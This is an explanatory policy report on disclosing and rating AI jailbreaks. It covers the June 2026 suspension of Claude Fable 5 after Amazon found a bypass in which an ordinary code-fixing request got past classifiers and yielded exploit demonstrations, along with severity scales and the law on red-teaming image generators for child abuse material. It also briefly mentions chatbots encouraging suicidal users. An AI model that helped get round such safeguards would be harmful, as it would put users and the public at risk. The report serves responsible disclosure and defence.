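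The trial could not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

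The trial gave participants a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It also banned outside help, whereas an attacker might have an experienced accomplice. All the participants were novices, so the trial cannot show how much a trained biologist would gain.

The age of the models is a greater problem. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Developers have since released much more capable models, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The result is reasonable evidence that a jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would not have given most novices a virologist's skills, but a poor reason to publish a biological jailbreak of a current model.

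Cyberattacks require no laboratory skills, so a jailbroken model may be more immediately useful to someone who can run what it produces. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to perform as well on public hacking tests after AISI jailbroke it as it had before. But Digital Watch notes that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Unlike the biology trial, which tested laboratory work, none of these tests compared how much damage people could do with and without a jailbroken model.

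### Measuring misuse before and after publication

None of these experiments measured misuse before and after a real attack was published. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, terrorist groups and states have used AI models, but these cases alone cannot show whether published jailbreaks made such misuse more common.

Developers are in the best position to test whether withholding an attack slows misuse, because they can see what people type. OpenAI already scans conversations for dangerous content and reviews accounts that reach set levels of risk. It could count how many accounts tried a technique in the weeks before and after a paper described it, and compare the change with the change for similar techniques that researchers had reported only in private.

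A count of attempts to use a published attack would be hard to interpret. Curious readers and other researchers also try published attacks, so a rise in attempts would not necessarily mean a rise in misuse. The developer often introduces a fix at about the same time as the paper appears, which could hide the effect of publication. Attackers may use the idea on another company's model, where the developer cannot see them. The developer's monitoring is also most likely to miss the attacks that work best.

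A smaller experiment could at least show how much each level of detail helps an attacker. Researchers could divide volunteers of similar skill into groups and tell one group only that a weakness exists, another what general type of attack exposed it, and a third how the method works. No group would see the original prompt, and the researchers could time how long each took to produce a working bypass. The forbidden output could be something harmless, such as the word "purple", provided that the bypass did not also work on the safeguards against serious harm.

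## The Claude Fable 5 report and the scales for rating a jailbreak

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest public model for almost three weeks because of a jailbreak report that very few people had read. Officials, the company and outside experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, partly because the industry had no common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic and later the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed rating scales.

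### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic set its classifiers to block more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

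Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June. According to Fortune (2026), White House officials encouraged Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threatened the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

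Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

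No government had restricted an AI model in this way before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

### What the bypass produced

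The bypass was an ordinary request to fix code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described the test in a blog post. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes her as writing that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 found several of these flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

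Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work that its classifiers were blocking as a precaution, and not to any ability unique to Mythos.

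These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that older models could not, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. Someone had already found the catalogued flaws, and the researchers knew where they had planted the others, so neither set was likely to show whether Fable 5 could find flaws that every other model misses. To learn that, a tester would have to make the same request about code containing flaws that other models had already missed. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

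Anthropic's fix is consistent with its view that the answers were mostly harmless. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to the older Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so a user who repeated Amazon's test might still get the answer. This is sensible if the requests are routine debugging, but it would be strange if Anthropic thought the answers threatened national security.

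### The government's case and its critics

The administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. CyberScoop reports that the administration was reacting to a second researcher's claim as well as to Amazon's findings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the official account the day after the suspension. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports him as saying that the government had warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not serious.

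The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic measured what the jailbreak had produced, whereas the administration worried about the abilities that the safeguard was meant to block. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because none was as capable as Mythos. On that view, it is not reassuring that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards gives access to a less dangerous model. This concern is a reasonable ground for an urgent investigation, but it justifies a shutdown only if there was a fair chance that the same jailbreak gave access to more dangerous abilities, and officials have not published evidence that it did.

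Moussouris thought the response was far out of proportion to the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that "all AI models need to be able to help defenders in exactly this way". Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the report and has handled vulnerability disclosure at Microsoft and advised the government on cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) notes. But Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, and nobody on the government's side has published a comparable review.

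Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter calling on the government to reverse the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatories by the Sunday evening, including the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 150. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The letter claimed that no real risk justified the restrictions. Few signatories can have seen Amazon's report, so their number is better evidence that defenders were worried about losing the models than that the bypass was harmless.

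Someone can agree with Moussouris about the bypass and still think Anthropic should have complied. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that there was no jailbreak, but that the White House must be able to have a model taken offline for good reason and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. A short voluntary pause would have given both sides time to test the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. Anthropic's source says the company received no details of the threat, which would have made it hard to know what to fix.

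### Whom to tell first

Security researchers customarily tell the developer first. It is not clear whether Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before it called the White House. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice and that it does not share details of those discussions. The companies had a private channel. Amazon has belonged to the Frontier Model Forum since May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*), and in March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, including jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes its terms).

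It can make sense to tell a government at the same time, because it may know of attacks already under way, can warn banks and power companies, and can put pressure on a developer that ignores the report. But it matters who in government hears first. CAISI employs people who can reproduce a jailbreak and try it on other models, whereas a cabinet minister has to rely on a summary, which may come from one of the developer's competitors, customers or, like Amazon, investors. In June a company took the report to senior politicians, who acted within about a day.

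CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a permanent process for such reports. The agencies would reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate the risk and inform the rest of the government. Testing other models would have been especially useful in June, since Anthropic and its critics disagreed mainly about what the bypass added. CNAS also wants the process to "authorize public disclosure". If that meant researchers needed the agencies' permission to publish, the government would gain a new power over independent research, which an agency could use to suppress a finding that embarrassed it or a favoured company.

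A jailbreak reported only to the developer may still reach the government. Since the suspension, Anthropic has promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. This helps if the officials are technical staff who can judge the finding. Researchers who report a severe jailbreak to a company in confidence should therefore ask who else will see it.

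A careful report makes a government less likely to overreact. Amazon's researchers, or anyone in their position, could run the same request on several older models and include the results in the report. They could separate what the model did from what they fear it might do, and list the dangerous tasks they did not try. They could also say what response they think is proportionate, such as a change to a classifier. None of this takes long compared with finding a jailbreak, and it gives a minister's advisers something to check.

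The suspension also harmed people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Security teams in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although nobody had reported a bypass of the version they used. Moussouris argued that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster, which is harder without the best tools. In a follow-up post on 2 July, Moussouris added that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese AI developers without slowing them down. A researcher who foresees consequences like these may decide not to report a minor bypass. Developers may also become less willing to let outsiders test a new model if one finding could lead to its suspension.

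### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it had been working on with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 so that organisations can decide what to fix first. CJS has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4, which are informational, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

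An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as vulnerability scanners and other AI models. The maximum of 4 is for answers at the level of an expert, or ones that greatly speed up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences. If many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones, the score falls.
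- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it. The skill in question is skill with language models. Expertise in hacking counts under capability gain.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and so does one that is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique gets 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. SecurityBrief UK describes a middle step for techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would uncover.

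The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The company may raise this level but may not lower it. It might raise it because the jailbreak combines dangerously with another unfixed one, or because a single answer is alarming enough by itself. But if a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, the assessor stops there and records it as CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

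A jailbreak scores 0 on the discoverability axis if the researcher keeps it confidential, and the maximum if the researcher publishes it. This accurately reflects the danger to the public, because more people can use a published attack. But if a company uses the total score to decide what to fix first, a confidential report may wait behind a jailbreak that somebody posted online. A company could avoid this by setting its deadline for a fix based on the score the jailbreak would get if it leaked.

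### Two findings scored

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find it at that time and assumes that no other tool could have done so, which makes the capability gain high. If the jailbreak could find nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth, which would reduce the total. But the draft lets the company raise the level when a jailbreak reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

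If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is 0, since every scanner now detects it. The assessor stops there and records CJS-0. The model does the same thing it would have done before scanners detected Log4Shell, but an attacker can now get the answer from a free scanner. A CJS level therefore needs a date. A jailbreak rated critical at a model's launch could be rated informational two years later, so researchers who want to publish an old attack would have a reason to ask for a new rating.

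The rating of Amazon's finding depends heavily on whose account an assessor accepts. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0, even though the request was short, needed no skill and would occur to any programmer. If the administration is right that the bypass opened dangerous parts of Mythos, the capability gain is close to 4. The technique worked on several flaws, so its breadth is above 0, and it would score highly for ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The overall rating would probably be high or critical.

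Both sides can agree on three of the four axes and still rate a jailbreak at opposite ends of the scale. The framework would have identified the central question in the June dispute, whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models did not, but it would not have settled it. CAISI could have begun to answer that question in hours by running the request on a few other models. A fuller answer would also have needed the harder code that other models had failed on.

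### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped to found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company had worked on the framework. Kumari reports that the Forum will try the framework on various jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises people not to rely on the ratings before then.

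The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (severity) | No better than existing models or tools | The jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope (severity) | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
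| Ease of deployment (likelihood) | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery (likelihood) | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a rating from low to critical. This can underrate a jailbreak that is dangerous but hard to find and use. Suppose one jailbreak offers a small capability gain (1) but scores 3 on everything else, for a total of 10. Another scores 3 for both gain and scope, but takes great skill and expense to find and use, so it scores 0 on both measures of likelihood, for a total of 6. The first would rank well above the second, although a foreign intelligence service could afford the second and do far more damage with it.

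The Forum seems to have anticipated this, because it treats capability gain as the most important component and as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Presumably, a large gain guarantees a minimum rating and a small one limits how high the rating can go. A jailbreak with no gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores, much as it would under Anthropic's stop rule. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a low rating can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures, such as enforcing usage policies, should be enough to deal with it.

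On the administration's assumptions, Amazon's finding would score 3 for capability gain. It would get 1 or 2 for scope, since finding flaws and demonstrating how to exploit one are closely related tasks. It might get 2 for deployment, because a novice could type the request but would still have to turn the results into an attack. It might also get 2 or 3 for discovery, for a total of 8 to 10 points out of 12. On Anthropic's assumptions, it would get the lowest rating.

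Both scales compare a jailbreak with whatever else an attacker could use, including other companies' models. This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm one jailbreak does, but it means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak found in another company's model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* points out that attackers can move to another model when one refuses them. If a jailbreak of a well-defended model offers only what Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already provide under simple attacks, its capability gain is close to 0. Each company could then truthfully rate its own jailbreaks as unimportant while attackers had several to choose from. A second score, measured as if every other model had sound safeguards, would reveal this problem.

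0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes the opposite approach. 0DIN, a company that deals in reports of AI flaws, scores a jailbreak out of 10 based on how many vendors it affects (25% of the score), how many models it affects (15%), how many subjects it works on (30%) and how faithful the answers are to the request (30%). In its worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors (1.5 points) and 7 of 10 models (1.05), works on 2 of 3 subjects (2) and produces answers that are 80% faithful (2.4), for a total of 6.95.

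Under this formula, a jailbreak that works on many companies' models gets a higher score. Under CJS, working on many models can reduce the score to 0, because an attacker who can get the answer anywhere gains little from any one model. 0DIN's score helps someone decide how many companies to notify, while CJS helps one company decide how fast to act.

### Who should do the grading

Developers have practical advantages in grading jailbreaks of their own models. They know what a model can do without safeguards, can see how the classifiers handled each request, and can begin as soon as a report arrives. But they also have a stake in the result, because a high rating may bring bad publicity, an expensive repair or, after June, a government order. Anthropic had to assess Amazon's finding while its own main product was offline, and it concluded that the finding was minor. It may well have been right,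 but readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account for the details of the tests.

The rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but it doesn't apply if a company scores capability gain at 0, because the stop rule then ends the scoring before there is a total. The capability gain score therefore needs outside checking more than the others. A company could publish which models and tools it used for comparison and how many times it ran each, without publishing the prompt. It could also show the reporter the scores and let them ask an independent tester for a second opinion.

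CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the NSA. The CNAS scale has four axes: universality (how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on), depth (whether it survives long conversations and extended work by an agent), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the method). Depth is a useful addition. According to CNAS, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to longer work by an agent, and a model can do the most damage in a cyberattack during long tasks. Anthropic reported that jailbreak when it launched the model but evidently didn't count it as universal, since the company said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

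The government is not a neutral judge either. Axios describes the suspension as part of a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic over what the company's models may do. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would avoid crossing the White House. Government testers could still check a company's scores if they publish their reasoning and cannot be overruled by officials who want a particular answer. Readers would learn more from a disagreement between two published ratings than from either rating alone.

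### Harms outside cybersecurity

Both scales are for cyberattacks, and their assumptions do not transfer easily to other harms. For example, CJS gives a jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability a breadth score of 0, because its use is limited. But one correct and complete method for making a dangerous pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A biological scale would have to consider the worst harm a jailbreak makes possible before the number of tasks it helps with.

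Capability gain is also much harder to measure in biology. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with older models by checking whether each found the same flaws. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its result was still uncertain. A company can't wait that long to rate a report, so biological ratings would depend more on expert judgement. The Forum already publishes separate papers on biological evaluations and thresholds, which suggests that it does not expect one scale to cover everything.

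Comparison with existing tools does not work at all as a measure of harm when a jailbreak produces child sexual abuse material. If a jailbreak makes an image generator produce sexual images of a real child, it harms that child whether or not ten other programs could have produced the same image. Under a strict reading of CJS, a capability gain of 0 would end the assessment, and the finding would be rated informational. The harm is the output itself, so a rating should depend on what the system produces, whether the output depicts a real child and how many people could make the system do the same.

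Behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot's tendency to encourage a suicidal teenager, do not fit the scales either, because the danger arises in ordinary conversation without anyone having to discover or weaponise anything. Kumari summarises Microsoft's advice to judge a jailbreak incident by its consequences more than by the technique. This works better for these harms than any of the four-part scales. It would also improve the cyber scales, because the same bypass is far more serious in an agent with access to customers' records than in a chatbot with access to nothing.

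### A jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator kept back

Pliny the Liberator, who is known for giving jailbreaks away, publicly claimed in June to have bypassed Fable 5. On 24 July he claimed to have a universal jailbreak but, unusually for him, withheld it, so the public could not test the claim.

Pliny's record makes it plausible that he had found something, but his claim is not proof. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 that month does not contradict him, because it tried only basic attacks. But a jailbreaker who tries a few striking requests may overestimate how often a technique works. A reader cannot place the jailbreak on either scale without the number of requests, the success rate and some check on the quality of the answers.

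He could support the claim without publishing the prompt. He could submit it to Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks and still be free to say so. AISI or another independent tester could run it and announce only how often it succeeded. He could also post a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the prompt that does not reveal it. If he released the prompt after a fix, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that he had the prompt when he posted the hash. If the prompt were short, he would need to add random text before hashing it, or others could guess the wording and check it against the hash.

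The public benefit of withholding the prompt depends largely on whether Anthropic receives it. If it does, the company can work on a repair while few people know the attack. Otherwise, the weakness stays open to anyone who finds it independently, and others now know there is something to find.

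## Testing models for child sexual abuse material

In many countries, a tester who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may have committed a crime as soon as the image exists, even if the developer invited the test. This differs from jailbreaking a model into explaining a cyberattack, where the tester can keep the answer confidential until the developer repairs the safeguard.

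Keeping the image private does not prevent the harm either. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that the harm is done once someone creates the image. This is clearest when the image shows a real child. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a web page that linked to AI models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. It adds that offenders use AI images to groom and blackmail children, and that the growing volume of images could make real victims harder to identify.

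### American law

US federal law prohibits making, distributing and possessing CSAM, but its treatment of generated images depends on what they show. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court protected purely synthetic images as speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable real child. Federal possession law now covers AI-generated images in both of those categories, as well as images that are indistinguishable from a real child. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) gives faked pornographic images of teenage girls as an example of what the First Amendment does not protect.

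Testers cannot safely rely on the protection for synthetic images, because they don't know in advance whether the model's image will resemble a real child. It is also hard to predict whether an image will be found obscene, because that depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The value of the study may not protect testers, because the image itself must have such value.

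Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testing in federal or state law. Federal law provides a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This might help a tester who got an image by accident while testing something else, but it covers only possession, not deliberately producing the image.

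Online platforms must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that AI developers have reporting duties too. A tester who gets a commercial service to generate CSAM may therefore be reported. Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report all such AI-generated material, legal or not, and thereby overload a system that already received over 30 million reports a year.

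Kale and colleagues, some of whom work for the child-safety organisation Thorn, explain who may do what under American law. Hashes are digital fingerprints that identify known images without displaying them.

| Activity | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
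| Train a model on it | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Developers know their models and hotline staff know child sexual abuse material, but neither group is allowed to generate an image of abuse to test a safeguard. The police are allowed to, but they might lack the money or technical skill.

Some states also restrict the AI tools themselves. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee prohibits tools designed to produce it. Minnesota bars services from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, whatever the service was built for. A developer testing a general-purpose model is unlikely to break the Texas or Tennessee law, but neither law exempts it from the older offences.

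### Pfefferkorn's proposal for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued that the law discourages companies from making their models safer. Stanford HAI's *Student Misuse of AI-Powered Undress Apps* describes 52 interviews that she and her colleagues conducted between June 2024 and May 2025. They found that legal risk was limiting red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. The study also covered schools, police, legislators and victims, so only some of the interviews can have dealt with company testing. The interviews are good evidence that companies are worried, but they cannot show how many weaknesses the companies missed or how likely a prosecution is.

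The Stanford research recommended that Congress let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn returned to the subject in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that the law does not properly distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users. She wanted Congress to hold immediate hearings on what a safe harbour should cover, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

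The scope of the safe harbour would be difficult to settle, since offenders could claim to be researchers. But if it covered only companies testing their own models, independent researchers would gain nothing, and the public would have to trust each company's account of its results. Congress would also have to address state law, because most states have their own offences and a federal promise not to prosecute would not bind state prosecutors.

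### The British authorisation scheme

The United Kingdom has chosen to approve testers in advance. Its law covers generated images more fully than American law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 applies to photorealistic "pseudo-photographs", and a 2009 Act applies to non-realistic images such as cartoons. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), an English court accepted that genuine academic research could be a legitimate reason for possessing indecent images of children. But that defence does not apply to making an image, which is what a tester does if a prompt succeeds.

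On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced that it would let technology companies and child-safety charities test AI models before release, as reported in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation, Britain's hotline for reporting abuse imagery, as a possible tester. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says ministers could also authorise officials to test models. It says existing law blocked companies from testing, or put them at significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

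Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow a minister to make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether a technology could be used to create it. The defence can cover offences involving indecent images of children, abuse manuals and image generators, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

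The Act leaves most of the conditions to the regulations. These may allow the minister to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and create offences punishable by a fine for breaking the conditions. A minister promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The government says this is because delays in approving new testers could leave gaps in testing. That is a fair reason, but without that check it is more important for the government to publish the names of authorised bodies and the main conditions.

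Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give the minister power to create the defence. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defence was not yet operational, so testers could not rely on it.

Even when it is operational, the defence will cover only the listed offences. A charity will still need a developer's permission to test a hosted model, because the scheme does not override computer misuse law or the developer's terms. The defence will not bind American prosecutors if the model runs on servers in the United States. The scheme also does not require developers to have their models tested, although Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* includes a call to make testing mandatory.

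EU countries define their own offences, but a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets a minimum, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist. The directive requires countries to punish conduct committed "without right", and according to its preamble, this wording allows a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. A country could therefore permit some testing without new EU legislation, but researchers are protected only if national law provides the defence.

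### Testing without producing the material

According to Kale and colleagues, developers who cannot test directly either use harmless substitutes or avoid the subject. It is often unclear from public documents which they have done. Kale and colleagues audited 14 widely used image and video generators and found tests concerning children described in OpenAI's documentation for Sora and Sora 2, but not in Google's for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1. Midjourney had published no such document. The audit covered only what companies disclose, so a company that disclosed no tests may still have run them.

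Researchers have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models, so developers can begin by checking the training data. They compare the images' hashes with hashes of known CSAM. This misses images that no hotline has recorded, so they also use classifiers to look for unknown material, though classifiers make mistakes.

A model trained on perfectly clean data is not necessarily safe, because it can combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues showed this with harmless pictures from a public collection of celebrity faces. They trained models on blonde people without glasses and on people with glasses who were not blonde, and the models could then generate blonde people with glasses. In a similar experiment, training on 4,000 pictures of people with black hair and 64 of people with glasses was enough for the combination to appear in about 9% of images when the researchers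 tried to obtain it. Another team they cite removed 94% of the pictures of children from its training data, and its models could still generate children wearing glasses. Glasses are only a stand-in for sexual content, so these figures do not show how much cleaning a commercial model would need, but they are a strong reason not to accept the removal of nearly all the relevant images as proof of safety.

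Testing component capabilities separately addresses part of this problem. A developer might test whether a model can produce adult nudity and whether it can produce ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both might combine them, but the tests cannot show whether its safeguards would prevent this. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the real material differently from any substitute, and that offenders may customise models in ways the tests do not simulate. An offender can also combine several programs that seem harmless individually, so testing each one separately could find nothing wrong.

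A developer can test refusals by sending written requests to the safety filter with the image generator disconnected. Kale and colleagues say that prompting a model directly for CSAM is illegal in the United States, so the disconnection is essential. However, testers' requests may not resemble what offenders write, and few organisations have real examples. A filter's success also does not show what the model could generate without it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove the filter.

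*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to assess, without generating anything, whether someone has retrained an image model on CSAM. Only authorised organisations held the abuse-related data. Sites that host models could use such a method to screen uploads. But a jailbreak may still make a model produce CSAM even if nobody has specialised it for abuse, and this method isn't designed to find that weakness. Mai and colleagues want further research on whether such methods work on more types of model and withstand deliberate evasion.

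Authorised testing could help show how far to trust these indirect methods. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised bodies repeat the procedures on real material under section 111. A developer could then learn, without handling the material, whether its substitute test had given the right result.

### Objections to authorised testing

A successful direct test creates a new abuse image, which Mai and colleagues regard as victimising the child again. If a real child's likeness appears in the image, government permission does not change that. Supporters of direct testing can reply that offenders will otherwise find the same weakness and use it to make far more images. This argument is good if the developer will repair the model before release, but weak if people have already downloaded it.

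Testers can also limit the harm by using indirect methods first, never supplying a real child's name or picture, and stopping after one success. A single image proves that the safeguard failed, so there is no reason to require ten successes, as OpenAI did in its biology challenge. Kale and colleagues want developers to consult survivors about imperfect data cleaning, and regulators should likewise consult survivors about direct testing.

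An offender might also seek authorisation to get access to the material, or stored images might leak. The UK government kept the power to create an offence because of the risk that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. A fine seems light for such a breach, but the defence covers only testing, so someone who made images for another purpose could still face the original charge. Misuse would be harder to conceal if authorised organisations supervised their staff, logged every request and deleted images promptly. Keeping the number of testers small would also expose fewer people to distressing images.

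Critics may also doubt that testing commercial products would achieve much. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which offenders can retrain themselves. However, Grok showed that a mainstream service can let people who would never retrain a model make sexualised images easily. Developers of open-weight models could also use the scheme before release, while they can still change the model.

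A broad safe harbour could protect a careless company that later describes its failures as tests. Prior authorisation deals with this better, because the company must state what it will test and why before it begins.

### What researchers report instead

Researchers do not publish prompts, outputs or model configurations from tests for child sexual abuse material, even after the model is fixed. Any image produced remains illegal, and the prompt or configuration may still work on other models.

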